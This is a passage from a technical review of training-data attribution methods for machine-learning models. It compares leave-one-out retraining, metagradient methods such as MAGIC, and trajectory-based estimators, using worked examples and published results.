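Summers and Dinneen's results seem to conflict with this. They trained models identically for the first 50 of 500 passes, then let the randomness vary, and the final accuracies were still nearly as spread out as usual. But they measured something different from the two later studies, and they let the randomness vary until the end of training, whereas the later studies made one change and kept everything else the same. A single late disturbance may fade, while one that recurs at every step can keep pushing the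 runs apart. Removing an example falls in between, because it changes one batch in every pass.

### Training from scratch and fine-tuning

When a model is trained from scratch with many passes through the data, it sees every example early. With 128 passes, it has seen them all before 1% of training is complete, so removing any example disturbs the run close to its most sensitive period. Jordan also observed that changing only the first batch had much the same effect as altering a weight.

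Retraining once with the same seed still reveals the run-specific effect, but that effect may depend little on the example's content. If σ is 0.05 and the correlation is near zero, removing almost any example moves the loss up or down by about 0.07, and multiplying one weight by 1.001 does the same.

An engineer can check for training instability by adding a third arm to the pilot that keeps the same seeds and all the data but slightly alters one weight. If removing an example moves the loss no more than altering the weight does, the run-specific effect mostly reflects that instability. Some training recipes are much smoother, which matters for the derivative-based methods in the next section. Kwok and colleagues reduced the instability by using a wider, shallower network and raising the step size more slowly at the start, but could not eliminate it.

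By contrast, a language model that sees each passage once sees most of them after the early period. Their effects don't necessarily stay small, though. Speck and Shepard replaced a row of text that came about 2% of the way through training, and the final weights differed substantially.

Pairing usually works better for fine-tuning, which continues training an already trained model on new data. Kwok and colleagues found that pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, but how stable they were depended on the task. An image model pre-trained on 100 classes and fine-tuned on 10 was more stable than one trained the other way round. More pre-training did not always help. On two language tasks, the BERT checkpoint with the most pre-training had the highest barriers, and OLMo, a larger language model, showed a similar pattern on maths problems.

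Two models in the same loss valley can still produce different outputs for individual inputs, so a low loss barrier between them doesn't guarantee a high correlation for a particular query. For fine-tuning, it is reasonable to hope for a correlation of 0.9, but the correlation has to be measured for each task.

### Is leave-one-out retraining usable?

In 2023 Nguyen and colleagues ran what was in effect a very large pilot. Their main CIFAR-10 experiment used a small image classifier with 500 training images and 500 test images, which made 250,000 training-test pairs. They trained with ten seeds on the full data set, and again with ten seeds for each training image they removed. They kept the model from each of the last five passes through the data, so they had 50 models for each training set. The seeds changed the initial weights in one version of the experiment and only the batches in the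 other.

Nguyen and colleagues tested, for every pair of images, whether the average effect differed from zero. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing an average at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero. Averaged over all pairs, the leave-one-out p-values were 0.692 when the initial weights varied and 0.487 when the batches varied, though the appendix lists 0.623 under the same label as the second figure. On a version of MNIST with three digit classes and 150 training images, the averages were 0.331 and 0.025, respectively. They concluded that noise often outweighs the effect of a single example, so they advised relying only on stable pairs.

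The test miscalculates the standard error. It compares every model trained with the example to every model trained without it, and counts the resulting 50 × 50 = 2,500 differences as independent observations, even though each model appears in 50 of them. Even if all 100 models were independent, the divisor should be 50, so the standard error is about 7 times too small. The 50 models in each arm also come from only ten runs. If the five models from each run are nearly identical, the divisor should be 10 and the standard error is about 16 times too small. Both arms start from the same initial weights, which could reduce the true error, but to offset even the factor of 7, the correlation between same-seed models in the two arms would have to be 0.98.

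This error should make noise look like a real effect. If no training image had any effect, the published formula would give an average p-value of about 0.09 with independent models, or 0.04 with five near-copies per run. The 0.025 for MNIST is not far below 0.04, so it is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that almost every MNIST training image consistently influences every test image.

The CIFAR-10 figures are too high for the same formula. The p-values from a correct two-sided test would average 0.5 if there were no effects, and less if there were some. Many of the study's averages are above 0.5, and one reaches 0.786. Something else in the calculation probably overstated the noise, so the p-values are a poor guide to how many pairs have a real effect.

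For many pairs, the effect varied across pairs of models by more than its average size, a finding that does not depend on the test. A single retraining therefore gives little information about the mean effect, but the mean can still be nonzero and measurable. In the worked example, the difference between two unrelated runs has a standard deviation of 0.071, 14 times the effect, and 800 runs per arm still give a usable estimate.

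Trusting only stable pairs is problematic because whether a pair passes a significance test depends on the number of models trained as well as on the example. If no example had any effect, a correct test at the 5% level would still pass about 12,500 of 250,000 pairs by chance. Anyone who selects pairs this way should confirm them with new seeds.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". They tested this with a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. They predicted the measurement for one query after removing one training example at a time, using unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example through the steps of training. The correlation between these predictions and the results from individual retrained models was close to zero. As they averaged over more seeds, the correlation between the predicted and actual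 averages rose, approaching 90% with hundreds of seeds. They chose the seeds for the original and retrained models independently, so the result did not rely on pairing.

A short calculation shows why the number of seeds matters so much. Suppose σ is 0.05, the true mean effects of different examples have a standard deviation of 0.005, and a method predicts every one of them perfectly. Its expected correlation with the retraining results is about 0.10 with one retraining per example, 0.30 with ten and 0.89 with 400. (Noise in the baseline shifts every effect on the query equally, so it does not matter here.)

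Nguyen and colleagues reported that average scores did not correlate with leave-one-out averages for any of the approximate methods they tested. With ten seeds, noise might have made even a perfect method look poor. When they kept only low-noise pairs, the correlations improved but remained weak, so noise may not be the whole explanation.

The reply is convincing for the mean effect, at least in a model small enough to retrain hundreds of times, but it does not help with the run-specific effect.

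## Estimating the effect on one model by differentiating its training run

The metagradient is the derivative of the measurement with respect to the data weights. We can compute it in a single pass back through one model's training run, and it estimates every example's effect on that model. Each training step is a differentiable formula, so we can use the chain rule to calculate how a small change in an example's weight affects the finished model.

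### Following one example through two steps

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training rule, moves the model's weights a short way down the slope of each batch's loss. With step size η and b examples per batch,

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η/b) · Σⱼ wⱼ ∇ℓⱼ(θₜ)

where the sum runs over the batch and wⱼ is the data weight of example j. Let uₜ be the derivative of θₜ with respect to wᵢ, the data weight of the example we care about. It starts at zero, because the initial weights don't depend on the data. Differentiating the update, with all data weights at 1, gives

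uₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) uₜ − (η/b) ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ)

Here Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch's average loss and I is the identity matrix. The last term is the new change from example i, and it appears only when the batch contains i. The term before it carries forward the change from earlier steps. That earlier change shrinks in directions where the loss curves upwards, if the step size is moderate, and grows in directions where the loss curves downwards.

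The earlier three-point example fits the line y = θx to A = (1, 0), B = (1, 2) and C = (2, 5). Every batch contains all three points, the step size is 0.25 and θ starts at 0. The first step takes θ to 1, as before, and the second takes it to 1.5.

At θ = 0, the gradient of C's loss is −10, so u₁ = −(0.25/3) × (−10) = 0.833. The Hessian is 2, so the second step keeps 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 of that. At θ = 1, the gradient of C's loss is −6, which adds another 0.5:

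u₂ = 0.5 × 0.833 + 0.5 = 0.917

Removing C should therefore lower θ by 0.917. Repeating both steps without C, while still dividing by 3, actually lowers it by 1.194. The estimate was exact after one step but is 0.278 too small after two because, like the influence function, it includes C's own curvature. With that curvature included, the second step keeps 0.5 of the earlier change, rather than the 0.83 it would keep without C.

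### Forward mode and reverse mode

The recursion for u runs in the same direction as training, so programmers call it forward mode. One pass gives the effect of one data weight on every parameter of the finished model, and multiplying the result by ∇m gives the effect on any query. The pass only has to keep u in memory along with the model, but each data weight needs its own pass, so a data set of 50,000 examples needs 50,000 passes.

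Reverse mode starts from the measurement and works back. Let Δₜ be the derivative of the measurement with respect to the model's weights at step t. At the end of training it is ∇m(θ), and each step back multiplies it by the same matrix as before:

Δₜ = (I − ηHₜ) Δₜ₊₁

contribution of example i at step t = −(η/b) · ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ)ᵀ Δₜ₊₁

An example's metagradient is the sum of its contributions over all the steps. In the line fit, the measurement is the loss on the test point (1, 3). The gradient of this loss at θ = 1.5 is −1.5, so Δ₂ is −1.5 and Δ₁ is 0.5 × (−1.5) = −0.75. Removing an example lowers its data weight from 1 to 0, so the predicted effect is minus the metagradient.

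| Example | From step 2 | From step 1 | Metagradient | Predicted effect of removal | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.125 | 0 | +0.125 | −0.125 | −0.122 |
| B | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.250 | +0.250 | +0.287 |
| C | −0.750 | −0.625 | −1.375 | +1.375 | +2.505 |

One backward pass covers all three examples and ranks them correctly, although its estimate for C is little more than half the true effect.

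Reverse mode suits questions about how a large data set affected one prediction, while forward mode suits questions about how one part of the data affected many predictions. Forward mode can also change several data weights together, so a single pass is enough to estimate how one author's books affected every query. The two modes also differ in memory use. Gunn (2026) points out in *How to sketch a learning algorithm* that reverse mode needs the intermediate values of the whole computation, and that recomputing them to save memory takes more time.

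### REPLAY and MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom compute the metagradient in reverse mode with an algorithm called REPLAY, and they call the resulting attribution method MAGIC. Language models usually train with Adam, an optimizer that keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. These averages affect later steps, so the state of training has to include them, and the derivative has to pass through them too. The procedure is as follows:

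1. Train the model with every random choice fixed, saving a few of the states along the way.
2. Compute the derivative of the measurement with respect to the final state.
3. Go to the last training step and load or recompute the state it started from. Record the contribution of each example in the batch, then move the derivative back one step.
4. Repeat until the first step, and add up each example's contributions.

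Saving every state would take too much space. For a model with 86 million weights trained with Adam, one state takes about 1 gigabyte in 32-bit numbers, so a run of 30,518 steps would fill about 31 terabytes. REPLAY saves only a few states and recomputes the others by rerunning parts of the training.

In an eight-step run, for example, the program might save the states before steps 1, 5, 7 and 8. It can then go back through steps 8 and 7 without repeating any steps. Repeating step 5 gives it the state before step 6, so it can go back through steps 6 and 5. For steps 4 and 3, it repeats steps 1 to 3, saving the state before step 3 along the way. Finally, it repeats step 1 to get the state before step 2. In all, it repeats five steps and never holds more than four states.

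For a run of T steps, Ilyas and Engstrom report that the computation takes T + T log T training steps, with about log T states in memory. For 30,518 steps, that is around 15 states instead of 30,518. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source attribution library, describes an alternative that needs more disk space but less computation. Its computation grows in proportion to T and its storage in proportion to √T. In a run of 10,000 steps, for example, one could save every hundredth state, then recompute one stretch of 100 steps at a time, so that each step runs only twice. Both methods require deterministic training, because the repeated steps have to reproduce the original states.

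In practice, one query costs Ilyas and Engstrom three to five times as much as training the model. The pass then predicts the effect of removing any set of examples R:

predicted effect of removing R = −(sum of the metagradients of the examples in R)

### Smoothness in the data weights

An exact derivative can still give a bad prediction. Suppose that removing a fraction ε of an example changes the loss by 0.1ε + 0.001 sin(1000ε). Removing the whole example then raises the loss by about 0.101. The derivative at ε = 0 is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so the predicted increase for full removal is 1.1, about 11 times too large. The error comes from the sine term, which is steep at ε = 0 even though it never changes the loss by more than 0.001.

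Ilyas and Engstrom therefore require training to be smooth in the data weights, meaning that small changes to those weights only slightly change the metagradient. Doubling a small change in an example's weight should then roughly double the effect. They acknowledge that many standard training routines are not smooth, and argue that for these routines no method that adds up the effects of separate examples can predict well. Bergson's *Limitations* page also warns that MAGIC relies on a smooth training setup.

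This is the same instability described in the previous section. If multiplying one model weight by 1.001 can make a training run produce a different model, slightly changing an example's weight can too, which makes the loss a jagged function of the data weights.

Some causes of roughness have simple remedies. Adam divides each update by √v, where v is the average squared gradient, and the slope of √v grows without limit as v approaches zero. Replacing √v with √(v + ε_root), where ε_root is a small constant, removes the problem. Ilyas and Engstrom set ε_root to 10⁻⁸ for one language model and 10⁻⁶ for another. Their image classifier uses log-sum-exp pooling, a smooth substitute for picking the largest of several values. But finding a smooth version of a training recipe can take work.

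As a shortcut, they also suggest training for a few hundred steps in the ordinary way and treating the result as the starting point. This skips the early period, when Kwok and colleagues found training most sensitive to small changes. However, the scores then leave out the effect of the data used in those steps. An example that appears both before and after the new starting point is scored only on its later appearances, and one that appears only earlier gets no score.

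### How well MAGIC predicts retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random subsets of the training data and retraining with everything else fixed. Their three models were:

- ResNet-9, an image classifier, trained from scratch on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10
- GPT-2, a language model with about 125 million weights, fine-tuned on 4,608 passages from Wikipedia
- Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, fine-tuned on roughly 300,000 examples of instructions and answers through small added matrices, a technique called LoRA

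With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's average LDS was 0.96 for ResNet-9 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B. The best existing method tested reached 0.25 on ResNet-9, and none did better than chance on Gemma-2B. These methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, are designed to predict a training procedure's average behaviour, so a test with a fixed seed puts them at a disadvantage. MAGIC's predictions had the right size as well as the right order, whereas the other methods' scores had to be rescaled to be plotted on the same axes.

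Quirke and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment with their own code. Across 50 queries and 400 retrained models, MAGIC's average LDS was 0.983. The next best method, SOURCE, which approximates the same derivative with less computation, scored 0.387.

The predictions become less accurate as more data is removed. Ilyas and Engstrom attribute this to curvature, since a straight-line estimate drifts from the true function farther from the full data set. Chen and colleagues report scores for two other models. For a ResNet-9 trained from scratch for 2,000 steps, MAGIC scored 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a 92-million-weight language model fine-tuned for 256 steps, it scored above 0.99 at both removal levels. The fine-tuning used a very small step size, so it probably changed the model too little for curvature to matter.

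All these tests remove data at random. Quirke and colleagues also tried a targeted removal. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight language model on 130 million tokens (word fragments), mostly from texts related to biosecurity, and used MAGIC to score each token's effect on the model's loss on a biosecurity exam. Retraining without the 10% of tokens scored as most helpful raised that loss by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. This is good evidence that the scores identified the right tokens, but it does not show that MAGIC could have predicted the size of the increase.

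Gunn doubts that adding up separate effects is good enough. Results from random removals may be a poor guide to the effect of removing many closely related examples, which is what questions about copyright or harmful knowledge usually involve, and extra computation does not reduce the error of a straight-line estimate. Gunn's method also keeps higher-order derivatives. In the two-step line fit, θ is a quadratic function of C's data weight, so the second-order term supplies exactly the missing 0.278.

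A full set of second derivatives for n examples would contain n² numbers, far too many to store, so Gunn samples them. The method changes all the data weights together in a random direction by an amount z, which is left as a variable. Every number in training then becomes a short polynomial in z, whose coefficients contain the higher derivatives along that direction. Results from many random directions can be combined to predict the effect of removing any small set of examples, even for a query chosen after training.

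To reach an error of ε, Gunn's method needs about 1/ε² times the computation of ordinary training, multiplied by logarithmic factors. An error of 0.1 therefore requires at least as much computation as 100 training runs. The proof assumes that the higher derivatives shrink quickly, a condition Gunn calls stability. Gunn has checked this condition only in small experiments with microgpt, a minimal language model.

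### Covering many queries with MAGE and SPELL

MAGIC needs a new backward pass for every query, so 500 queries take at least as much compute as 1,500 training runs. Chen and colleagues reduce the compute by using each pass for a mixture of queries. The backward pass is linear in the derivative it starts from, so if it starts from the sum of two queries' gradients, it returns the sum of their metagradients.

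The remaining problem is to separate the queries again. Suppose there are three training examples, and the metagradients of two queries are (2, −1, −1) and (1, 1, −2). One backward pass gives their sum, (3, 0, −3). A forward pass in the direction of that sum then measures how far each query's metagradient points along it. Both queries get the same estimate, half the sum, or (1.5, 0, −1.5), which has a correlation of 0.87 with each true metagradient. More passes with other mixtures would separate the two.

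Chen and colleagues' two methods choose the mixtures differently. MAGE chooses them to minimise the total squared error in reproducing the whole table of metagradients, so it concentrates on queries with large metagradients. SPELL chooses them to maximise the LDS, which counts every query equally, so it estimates the size of each query's metagradient as it runs and gives more weight to queries with small metagradients.

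The distinction matters because the sizes span 8.6 orders of magnitude across 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, and the quarter of queries with the largest sizes accounts for 99.2% of the total squared size. A method can therefore reproduce that table almost perfectly while providing little information about half the queries.

The next table gives the average LDS over 500 queries after removing 1% of the data.

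| Backward passes | Method | ResNet-9 | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One query per pass | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 50 | Random mixtures | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 50 | MAGE | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 50 | SPELL | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | One query per pass | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 100 | Random mixtures | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 100 | MAGE | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| 100 | SPELL | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 | MAGIC | 0.91 | >0.99 |

SPELL is the best way to cover all 500 queries with a limited number of passes, but with a tenth of the passes it gets well under half of MAGIC's score. MAGE does slightly worse than random mixtures on this test, though it is much better at its own task of reproducing the table. With 100 passes on ResNet-9, its relative error there is 0.16, compared with 0.78 for SPELL. The pass counts leave out the forward pass that goes with each backward pass.

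Someone who cares mainly about 50 particular queries is better off giving each one its own pass. Those 50 then score about 0.91 on ResNet-9, and by subtraction the other 450 average only about 0.15. SPELL raises the average for all 500 to 0.34 but doesn't compute exact metagradients for any of them. One can tell in advance how uneven a set of queries is from the size of each query's gradient at the finished model, which ranks the metagradients almost perfectly (a correlation of at least 0.996 in both experiments).

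### A run of 30,518 steps

MAGIC has succeeded mostly on short training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom trained a ResNet-9 for 600 steps, and Chen and colleagues trained one for 2,000. Lee and colleagues tried MAGIC on language models trained from scratch for much longer, to find out which training data a model learns arithmetic from.

They trained models with 86 million and 152 million weights on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats, which they call families. Worked examples set out a problem and its steps, verbal procedures describe the steps in English, and code traces give them as lines of a program. Primitive facts are single calculations such as 88 × 2 = 176. The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. They tested the models on 200 problems of this second kind. The main 152-million-weight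 model solved all 200 and the 86-million-weight model solved 189, while models trained without arithmetic solved none.

Lee and colleagues first ran MAGIC over the whole training of the 86-million-weight model. As the derivative moved back through training, it grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at every step. Over 30,518 steps this compounds to

1.004^30,518 ≈ 8 × 10⁵²

1.005^30,518 ≈ 1 × 10⁶⁶

The largest standard 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A derivative that starts near 1 passes this limit after 18,000 to 22,000 steps, which would leave the first 27% to 42% of training without usable scores. In the experiment, 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined, and the largest finite score was 5.5 × 10³⁰.

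The recursion can produce such growth. Each step back multiplies the derivative by I − ηH, and this factor is greater than 1 in a direction where the loss curves downwards. An excess of only 0.004 per step is enough to cause the growth. But removing one 512-token block of text can't change the loss by 10³⁰. A derivative of that size may be correct for an extremely small change in the block's data weight, but it can't be used to estimate the effect of removing the block.

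A number format with a larger range would prevent the overflow but wouldn't make the scores more useful. Lee and colleagues instead limited the size of the derivative at each step backward through training (clipping), which doesn't change the trained model. All the scores were then finite, but their LDS was only 0.217 and 0.168 in two runs with different seeds. Each LDS was computed from 12 retrained models, which is too few to distinguish 0.2 from 0 but enough to rule out values above about 0.7.

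Raising ε_root to 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻² didn't solve the problem either, because the model then learned no arithmetic and there was nothing to attribute. Lee and colleagues found no setting that both let the model learn arithmetic and gave stable scores for the full run. They leave open whether another optimizer or another treatment of the backward pass could do both.

### Windows of 100 steps

Lee and colleagues then started from a saved checkpoint of the 152-million-weight model, trained it for 100 more steps on 25,600 new blocks, and attributed only those steps. They did this at four points in training and checked the results at each point against 48 retrainings, each leaving out a random 1% of the blocks.

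| Problems solved at the start of the window | Median LDS | Range over eight queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.980–0.995 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.863 | 0.777–0.960 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.992 | 0.983–0.996 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.985–0.994 |

The scores were least accurate when the skill was just appearing. Even then, they did far better than a common shortcut, which multiplies each block's gradient by the query's gradient at the starting checkpoint. The shortcut scored 0.21 and 0.13 on the two 152-million-weight windows where Lee and colleagues tried it. It still put arithmetic among the helpful data and web text among the harmful data, so a plausible-looking ranking is poor evidence that a method works.

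The estimates failed over longer windows. For the 86-million-weight model, with 256 blocks per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 and −0.08 for 400. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) gives a better explanation than overflow. The method treats a curved function as straight at each step, which adds a small error. This error increases with the learning rate, and the errors accumulate from the step that uses the example to the end of training. Overflow can't explain the failure, since growth of 0.5% per step multiplies the derivative by only about 7 over 400 steps.

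The limit is not a fixed number of steps, since the smoother ResNet-9 recipe still scored 0.91 after 2,000. Batch size also seems to matter. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, windows with 512 blocks per step scored 0.97 to 0.99, while a window with 64 scored 0.08. However, the windows with larger batches also had fewer steps, so the two causes are hard to separate.

Differentiating through a window also estimates only how removing a block affects the loss at the end of those 100 steps. That effect may have faded by the end of training, as it did for the passages in Speck and Shepard's experiment. The predicted changes are also small. In the first window, removing 1% of the blocks typically changed the loss by 0.08%.

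The training in these windows also differed from the original run. It used new blocks, a constant learning rate and 512 blocks per step instead of 64. So the scores apply to a short continuation of training, not to the steps that produced the model.

Differentiating through a window of training also cannot measure the effect of anything that happened before the window. Lee and colleagues trained one small model on code and another on web text, then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The model that had started with code solved 130 of the 200 problems, and the other solved 26. Attribution within the arithmetic phase was nearly perfect for both, with an LDS above 0.99, but it could not have shown that the earlier data caused the gap in their scores.

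### Blocks and families

The scores for individual blocks did not carry over from one run to another. Lee and colleagues compared windows that used identical blocks but differed in batch size, optimizer or ε_root, and found rank correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Across seeds, the correlations ranged from 0 to 0.08. The most influential 5% of blocks in two runs overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

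Since the scores predicted retraining well within their own windows, the disagreement must come mainly from differences in the effects themselves, not from estimation error. If each block's effect consists of a part common to all runs and a part specific to one run, a correlation of 0.08 means the common part accounts for 8% of the variance. An engineer would then have to average exact scores from about 50 runs to get a correlation of 0.9 with the common part.

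The results for families were more consistent. Lee and colleagues divided each family's share of the most helpful 5% of blocks by its share of all blocks, and did the same for the most harmful 5%. They call this ratio lift, and chance would give a lift of 1. They also deleted each arithmetic family in turn and, for comparison, the same number of web blocks (a quarter of the web text) or random blocks. After each deletion, they trained for eight passes through the remaining data, with three seeds each. The lifts below come from the window in which the skill was appearing, and the deletions start from the same checkpoint.

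| Family | Lift among helpful blocks | Lift among harmful blocks | Problems solved after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 |
| Web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 |
| Random blocks | – | – | 148 |

Worked examples and primitive facts were common among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, and the pattern recurred with other seeds, batch sizes and optimizers. These blocks have a strong effect on the loss, in either direction. The pattern doesn't mean that they usually help, since the average score within each family was close to zero and changed sign between windows.

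Yet without worked examples the model never learned the skill. Adding up scores that average nearly zero would not have predicted this. This is the kind of removal that worries Gunn, in which many similar examples disappear together and no others can take their place. The comparison is not a strict test of MAGIC, though, because the deletions lasted much longer than the window and their effect was measured by problems solved instead of loss.

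Ranking the four arithmetic families by lift worked better, giving the same order as the damage from deleting them. A random ranking would match that order 1 time in 24. Worked examples also share the test's format, so they may matter partly because they teach that format. The deletions also changed the share of arithmetic in the data, which was 42.9% after removing an arithmetic family, 50% after random deletion and 57.1% after removing a quarter of the web text. The larger share of arithmetic may be why the model solved more problems after the web text deletion than after random deletion.

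### How near to optimal?

Ilyas and Engstrom call MAGIC near-optimal, meaning that among methods that add up the effects of separate examples, it should predict best for small removals, because the derivative is by definition the best linear approximation close to the full data set. The scores of 0.96 and above show that, in some real training runs, this approximation still predicts well when 1% of the data is removed.

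In a rough run, removing even 1% of the data is too large a change for this to hold. The derivative in the ripple example was 1.1, but a line with slope 0.1 would have predicted the effect of every sizeable removal almost perfectly. One could find such a line by retraining on various subsets and fitting it to the results. So the failure of the full-run derivative in Lee and colleagues' experiment shows that the slope at one point was the wrong summary of the data's effects, but those effects may still have been predictable.

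Someone who plans ahead can choose a smooth training recipe, save the necessary states and get very accurate answers about the resulting model, at least for short runs. But if a model already exists and its training was rough, retraining with a smoother recipe would produce a different model. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the exact effects of single examples on the existing model would reveal little about the new one.

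## Estimating the effect on one model with less computation or access

MAGIC needs a training run that can be replayed exactly and a new backward pass for every query. Other methods need only a training log, a few checkpoints or the final weights, but most estimate something slightly different from the run-specific effect.

| What the user has | Method | What its number estimates |
|---|---|---|
| A log of every training step | SGD-influence, data value embeddings, AdamW-influence | The effect of removing an example from one step of this run, or from all the steps that used it |
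| A few checkpoints | SOURCE | The effect of removing an example, averaged over batch orders |
| Final weights and training data | Further training | The effect of leaving the example out if training continued |
| Final weights and training data | Damped influence function | A small local adjustment of the finished model |
| Final weights and training data | Bayesian influence function | The change in the average measurement over models near the finished one |

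### With a log of every step

Hara and colleagues introduced SGD-influence in 2019. The method records the batch, step size and model weights at every training step. After training, it runs the backward recursion from the previous section through this log and adds up each example's contributions.

Wang and colleagues, who took removal from a single step as their target, rearranged the formula so that the expensive part no longer depends on the query. For example i in the batch at step t, they compute a vector called a data value embedding:

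eᵢ = (η/b) · P · ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ)

estimated effect of removing i from step t = ∇m(θ)ᵀ eᵢ

Here P is the product of the factors I − ηH for all later steps, and θ is the final weights. The embedding is the predicted change in θ, so each new query takes only one dot product per example.

In the two-step line fit, C's embeddings are −0.417 for the first step and −0.5 for the second. The test point (1, 3) has gradient −1.5, so the estimated effects on its loss are +0.625 and +0.75. The test point (1, 1) has gradient 0.5, so the estimated effects are −0.21 and −0.25. Each embedding matches the actual change in θ from leaving C out of that step alone. Their sum is the derivative from the previous section, which falls short of the actual change from leaving C out of both steps.

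Multiplying out P for a large model is impractical, so Wang and colleagues replace each Hessian with the average of ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ over the batch. They can then work backwards from the last step:

eᵢ = (η/b) · (∇ℓᵢ − Σⱼ (∇ℓⱼ · ∇ℓᵢ) eⱼ)

where the sum runs over all examples j in later batches. Each later example reduces the embedding according to how similar its gradient is. An early passage about quantum computing, for instance, loses influence if many later passages cover the same subject.

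This shortcut is meant mainly for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, and it can fail badly with other losses. In the line fit, which uses squared error, it would estimate the curvature at the second step as 12.7 instead of 2, which would give the effect of the first step the wrong sign.

The program can save the gradients computed during training, compressed by random projection, so it doesn't have to compute them again. In a test on a language model with 410 million weights, Wang and colleagues processed 668 examples per second when preparing to answer queries, compared with 42 for LoGRA, an efficient version of the influence function. Both methods needed about 170 gigabytes of disk space and answered queries equally fast.

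On a small digit classifier trained with SGD, estimates from the embeddings correlated well with the effects measured by retraining, whether an example was left out of one pass or all of them. The influence function gives the same score in both cases, and that score correlated only weakly with the measured effect in each. The theoretical error bounds are less reassuring. For neural networks, Hara and colleagues' error bound grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. Wang and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't grow with the number of steps, but it requires a particular schedule of step sizes and assumptions that simplify real training.

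### When the formula assumes the wrong optimizer

SGD-influence and data value embeddings assume plain SGD, but most language models train with Adam or AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. If Adam's running average of squared gradients gives √v = 0.01 for one weight and √v = 1 for another, Adam turns equal gradients into updates that differ by a factor of 100, while the SGD formula treats the two weights alike.

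*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, published in May 2026, separates this mismatch from errors caused by the method's approximations and by hardware effects such as rounding. It also introduces AdamW-influence, which tracks how removing a gradient affects the weights and both of Adam's running averages. Tracking three quantities instead of one triples the computation and working memory. Random projection doesn't work here because Adam scales each weight separately and a projection mixes them. The method instead saves space by keeping a random selection of the weights.

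The paper compared both formulas with actual retraining, where each run left one example out of one step. The table gives rank correlations for models trained with AdamW.

| Model | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network on MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network on MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
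| GPT-2 on Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights) on instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Using the right optimizer makes the scores more accurate in every case, but they remain inaccurate for runs with high learning rates, even though those runs were short. The Llama model trained for only 64 steps, on 512 examples in batches of 8. A lower learning rate also makes the scores more accurate, but that doesn't help someone explain a model already trained at a higher one.

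Once the optimizer was corrected, the paper found that nearly all the remaining error on the fully connected network was in the predicted change to the weights, with little coming from the hardware or from converting that change into a change in loss. The paper attributes the remaining error to the accumulating straight-line errors described in the previous section, but its implementation also uses the ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ shortcut, and any error from that would also appear in the predicted weight change. For examples used just before the end of training, the ranking within a batch was almost perfect at all three learning rates tested.

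The error also varies between examples, and the paper estimates it without retraining. The estimate adds up the likely drift of the linear approximation over the remaining steps. It reuses values that AdamW-influence already computes and requires one extra Hessian-vector product per step. On the two MNIST networks, its rank correlation with the actual error was between 0.83 and 0.89. If this holds for larger models, users could tell which scores to distrust.

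Someone choosing training data during a run may not need to know its effect on the finished model. The paper scored candidate examples by their predicted effect K steps later and tried four values of K. The best K was 5 at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 at 10⁻³ and 25 at 10⁻⁴. A larger K includes more of an example's effect but also more error.

### With a few checkpoints

In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) report knowing of no exact derivative through training for a model with more than 300,000 weights. Their method, SOURCE, doesn't need the full training log. It divides training into a few segments and assumes that an example's average gradient and the average Hessian stay the same within each segment. Most of their experiments used six checkpoints and three segments.

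Suppose a segment has K steps with average step size η, average Hessian H and average gradient gᵢ for example i. Two formulas then replace the step-by-step recursion:

share of an earlier change that survives the segment = exp(−ηKH)

change from removing i during the segment = (1/n) · (I − exp(−ηKH)) · H⁻¹ · gᵢ

SOURCE multiplies the change from each segment by the surviving shares of all later segments, adds the results, and takes the dot product of the sum with ∇m(θ).

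The exponential acts separately on each direction of curvature. For a segment of 100 steps of size 0.1, SOURCE and the influence function both multiply the gradient by 0.1 in a steep direction with curvature 10 (leaving aside the 1/n). In a nearly flat direction with curvature 0.01, the influence function multiplies it by 100, but SOURCE multiplies it by only 9.5, because 100 steps of size 0.1 can't move the weights further than 10 times the size of a constant gradient.

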